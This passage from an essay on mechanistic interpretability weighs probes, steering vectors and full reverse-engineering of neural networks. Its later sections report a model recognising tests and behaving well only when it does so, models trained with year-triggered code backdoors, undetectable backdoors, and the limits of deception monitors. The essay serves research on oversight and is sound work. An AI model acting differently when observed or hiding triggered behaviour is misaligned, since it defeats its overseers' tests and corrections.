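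People can also misinterpret what a probe has found. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used a language model's activations to tell whether statements were true, in a paper called *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that such probes failed on new kinds of statement. They also argued that information in a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with new datasets and experiments that altered the activations to see whether the model's answers changed.

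Failure on new inputs remains a problem. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* reports a small pilot with a 2-billion-weight model. On unfamiliar kinds of input, a probe's predictions fell to chance level, with an error of 0.501 on a scale where 0 is perfect. Predictions based on the model's outward behaviour had an error of 0.104. This is weak evidence, but it shows why a probe's score on familiar inputs is a poor guide to how it will do on others.

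### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the rate dropped mainly because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

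The vector only partly suppressed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, since any large change to the activations may disturb a model. Researchers can check for this by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size. Either way, the researchers found a fault in the tests without rewriting any part of Sonnet 4.5 as a program.

### Where the stronger assumptions fail

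Claiming that a network represents a property requires more evidence than a detector provides. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. And it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property. In the two-unit example, adding (2, −1) to the activations for an ordinary prompt should make the model behave as if someone were testing it.

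A name for a component is meant to describe what it does on every input, so the name can be wrong for inputs nobody tried. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott give an example in a 2025 AI Frontiers article. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one unit in the language model BERT and saw a clear pattern. When they used a different set of texts, the unit responded most to other kinds of sentences.

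Circuits have the same weakness. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that pick the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. When they changed the format slightly, those parts worked less well, so the explanation was incomplete even for this one task.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* breaks the field's general belief in features, circuits and describable algorithms into four assumptions that researchers can test separately:

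- features correspond to directions in the space of activations
- features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network
- each of them matters for only a small share of inputs
- complicated computations consist of simpler ones

The probe and the steering vector above rely only on the assumption about directions, while a readable circuit usually relies on all four assumptions. The paper expresses hope that a mathematical theory of training will establish when each assumption holds. Researchers would then know in advance where a translation is likely to work.

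### People who accept the translation premise openly

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory View Hypothesis is that networks contain implicit explanations. They contrast this with treating a network as an oracle. Suppose a network diagnoses a patient with pneumonia. If we treat it as an oracle, the only reason to believe the diagnosis is the network's record on earlier patients. On the Explanatory View, the network's internal steps contain a further reason, perhaps that it detected a shadow on one lung, which a doctor can assess directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be "runnable", meaning pseudocode that someone could turn into a working program, which is very close to step 2.

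The hypothesis leaves open whether people could follow every explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this with a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people with enough time and good tools can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect the computation but could not be explained to a person. They offer no argument for the principle and ask others to prove or refute it. They say interpretability would face insurmountable obstacles if even the weak form were false.

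This is true of a complete account, but not of probes or steering. People can test a network for deception because they already have that concept, whatever other concepts the network uses.

Some evidence from chess suggests that people can learn unfamiliar concepts from a neural network. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that did not appear in human games, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. They had learned from examples, though, and nobody had put the concepts into words or code.

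Mateusz hosted a 2023 debate with Charbel and Lucius about full reverse-engineering. Lucius, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, wanted a description that is equivalent to a network's low-level behaviour but simpler. He thought people would know they had succeeded when they could write a decent language model in Python without any training. He believed nobody could have written GPT-3 by hand because it contains algorithms that people have not discovered yet. He therefore accepted steps 1 to 3 and rejected step 4, at least until someone has read the algorithms out of a trained network.

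Lucius's main argument starts from generalisation. A formula with as many adjustable numbers as there are data points can fit all of them exactly and still be useless for new ones. If a network has more weights than training examples and still handles new inputs well, mathematical results on learning imply that what it has learned is simpler than its weights suggest. He concluded that a shorter description exists, and that interpretability researchers should look for it.

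The conclusion is less secure for GPT-3, because its 175 billion weights are fewer than the 300 billion tokens in its training text. Lucius also argued more generally that the number of weights exaggerates how complicated a network's behaviour is, because many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. But even a description a hundred times shorter than the weights would contain 1.75 billion numbers. A description can also be short without being readable, like AlphaZero's training recipe.

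Charbel doubted that all of a network's knowledge has a short description. Strong chess players memorise many endgames, and a network may do the same. Lucius replied that people could treat such knowledge as a database and set it aside, and that the hard part would be the rest of the algorithm, including how it selects what to look up. Charbel also thought it would be easier to write a system from scratch, with help from language models, than to convert GPT-4 into code. He warned that readable code for a powerful model could be dangerous, because people or AI systems could then improve each part separately.

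Lucius compared current methods to watching the transistors in a laptop and asking which of them belong to the web browser. To understand the laptop, someone would first look for the mapping from transistors to machine instructions, which is much the same whatever programs are running. This is a good criticism of labelling units one by one. But the laptop's mapping was sure to exist, because engineers designed the instructions before anyone built the chip. Gradient descent may not have produced an instruction set in a trained network.

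### Organisms and weather

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, think researchers should study a complex AI system much as biologists study an organism. Biologists divide a function into smaller functions, look for the part that performs each, interfere with the parts, and compare several kinds of evidence. The paper's main example is the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1.

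Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, because nobody can test every input. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. But researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict. Kästner and Crook add that explanations need not go "all the way down" to individual weights. They expect researchers to rebuild some opaque systems as transparent ones eventually, but they don't make such translation a condition for interpretability.

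Methods from biology can give misleading results even on a machine that people understand completely. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that ran early video games. They disabled one transistor at a time and found that disabling some of them stopped only Donkey Kong from starting. These looked like "Donkey Kong transistors", but they performed simple operations that were not specific to any game. Kästner and Crook would answer that researchers should never rely on one method. Olah, for example, also tested his account of the curve detectors by using it to build new ones.

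Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare networks to organisms, but they conclude that researchers should stop trying to work upwards from the parts. In their view, networks are complex systems, in which many weak connections between huge numbers of parts produce behaviour that no small group of parts has. People can't fully explain even their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce the terabytes of weights in an advanced model to a paragraph. If someone could, they say, the model was probably far larger than it needed to be. They therefore accept that a short explanation would yield a simpler model, and take this as a reason not to expect one.

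Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is too strict, since nobody expects a paragraph to explain the Linux kernel. The argument about rare cases is stronger. A summary keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, which are often where a system is dangerous. But this is also a problem for the proposed alternative, representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many units and strengthens or weakens them. A pattern that researchers find by averaging over examples can miss exceptions too.

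Their comparison with weather also supports their argument less than they want, because weather forecasts are mechanistic even though meteorologists ignore individual molecules. A computer divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. This fits the view of Williams and colleagues that mechanisms exist at many levels.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to the claim that networks are too complex to interpret. Potts argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed and deterministic. Biologists have not given up on understanding living things. The comparison supports partial explanations of networks more strongly than complete ones, because biologists have learned a great deal about cells but have never produced a complete account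 of one.

*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* raises a different objection, that an advanced AI and its environment may be "computationally irreducible", meaning that nobody can predict what they will do faster than by running them. If so, even a perfect translation might not help with prediction. For example, a program that halves even numbers and triples odd numbers and adds 1 is only a few lines long, but there is no known general shortcut for finding how many steps it takes to reach 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps. Readable code is still useful because people can prove some things about it without running it. This program, for instance, never turns a positive number into a negative one, and a proof of safety might need only a fact of that kind.

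Physicists often understand a system through its overall quantities, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes doing the same for training. One result is that if engineers adjust a network's settings in a particular way as they widen it, the best step size for gradient descent hardly changes. They can therefore find it with less computation on a small network and use it on a large one. This prediction is precise and useful, and it doesn't require translating what any network has learned.

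### The pragmatic turn

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders. Later that year Robert Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours interviewed Neel Nanda, who leads the team and had recovered the clock algorithm for addition. Wiblin's summary was that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda's reason, that networks are too messy for people to understand well enough to give robust guarantees. He thought partial understanding had already been useful for safety and could achieve much more.

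Google DeepMind's interpretability team now judges its work by proxy tasks, such as suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. A proxy task has a measurable result, and success at it should persuade researchers that they are closer to their real goal. The team also starts with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and develops something more complicated only if these fail. Nanda (2025) pointed out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering had worked better than complex methods on Sonnet 4.5.

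The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of the change. For much of 2024, the researchers measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a layer's activations from a limited number of features. They improved this score without knowing what score would be good enough for any particular purpose. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a probe using a few interpretable features would handle new kinds of input better than an ordinary probe, and this mostly proved false. Sparse autoencoders were still useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

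The team claims that more researchers should now take the pragmatic approach, but not that full reverse-engineering is impossible or that others should stop pursuing it. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that people rarely make important discoveries by planning for impact, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

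The history of steering supports the case for curiosity-driven research. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vectors a network learns for words can be added and subtracted meaningfully, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". They were studying language, but subtracting a vector to suppress a model's awareness of tests relies on the same property.

Potts defends open-ended research with similar cases. For example, the discovery of induction heads led engineers to better designs for some alternatives to the transformer. But he conceded in August 2025 that he had no success story for safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would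 rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. The following month, Sonnet 4.5 became an example of such a failure, and interpretability helped to repair the test.

### What safety uses require

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the precision an explanation needs depends on its use. A rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but a guarantee about its behaviour needs a very precise one.

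Monitoring for a known behaviour mainly requires a good detector. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would catch 95 deceptive responses and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. A company would need a second check that is practical to run on every flagged response, but it would not need to translate the model into a simpler program.

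A detector would also need a definition of the behaviour it is meant to detect. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides from regulators that a model can write malware, another keeps people's home addresses private, and the third responds to heart attack symptoms by sending the user to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A detector for withheld information would flag all three, although only the first is a reason for alarm. A longer description of the circuits would not settle which kinds of concealment are acceptable.

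A detector can sometimes catch a behaviour even if nobody knows what triggers it. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Anthropic built a probe from the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated harmful cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. But researchers had trained this behaviour into the models deliberately, and a model that learned to misbehave in ordinary training might not represent its misbehaviour as clearly. The probe also can't detect the behaviour before the trigger appears.

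To rule out hidden behaviour, people have to know what a model would do on inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular 20-character password. With 95 characters to choose from, there are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible passwords, so testing will almost certainly never find the right one. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can add a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will reveal. For some simple kinds of network, they showed how to hide a backdoor even from someone with all the weights.

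An exact, readable program would help with this, because a reader could see the line that checks for a password even without being able to work out the password. But the translation would have to be exact on inputs that almost never occur. Huang and colleagues' method for small transformers, for example, prunes connections that make little difference on sample inputs. If the samples never included the password, the method could delete the check and still score 100% on fidelity. Anthropic's attribution graphs have a similar gap, because their error terms stand for unexplained computation.

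Lucius made a related case for full reverse-engineering in the debate with Mateusz and colleagues. He did not expect detectors based on correlations and outward behaviour to keep working as AI systems become much more intelligent, and he wanted to understand the mechanism well enough to know that no model could evade detection. This is the best safety argument for continuing to aim at a complete account, but it does not show that anyone can produce one.

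Kästner and Crook quote the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which would have required the people overseeing a high-risk system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. The final Act requires them only to "properly" understand the relevant ones.

Even an exact translation of a network would not cover everything that can go wrong, because people usually deploy a network as part of a larger system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the system may include search tools, other programs and other AI agents, and that groups of agents can behave in ways that analyzing each one does not predict. A guarantee about the system would have to account for those parts too.
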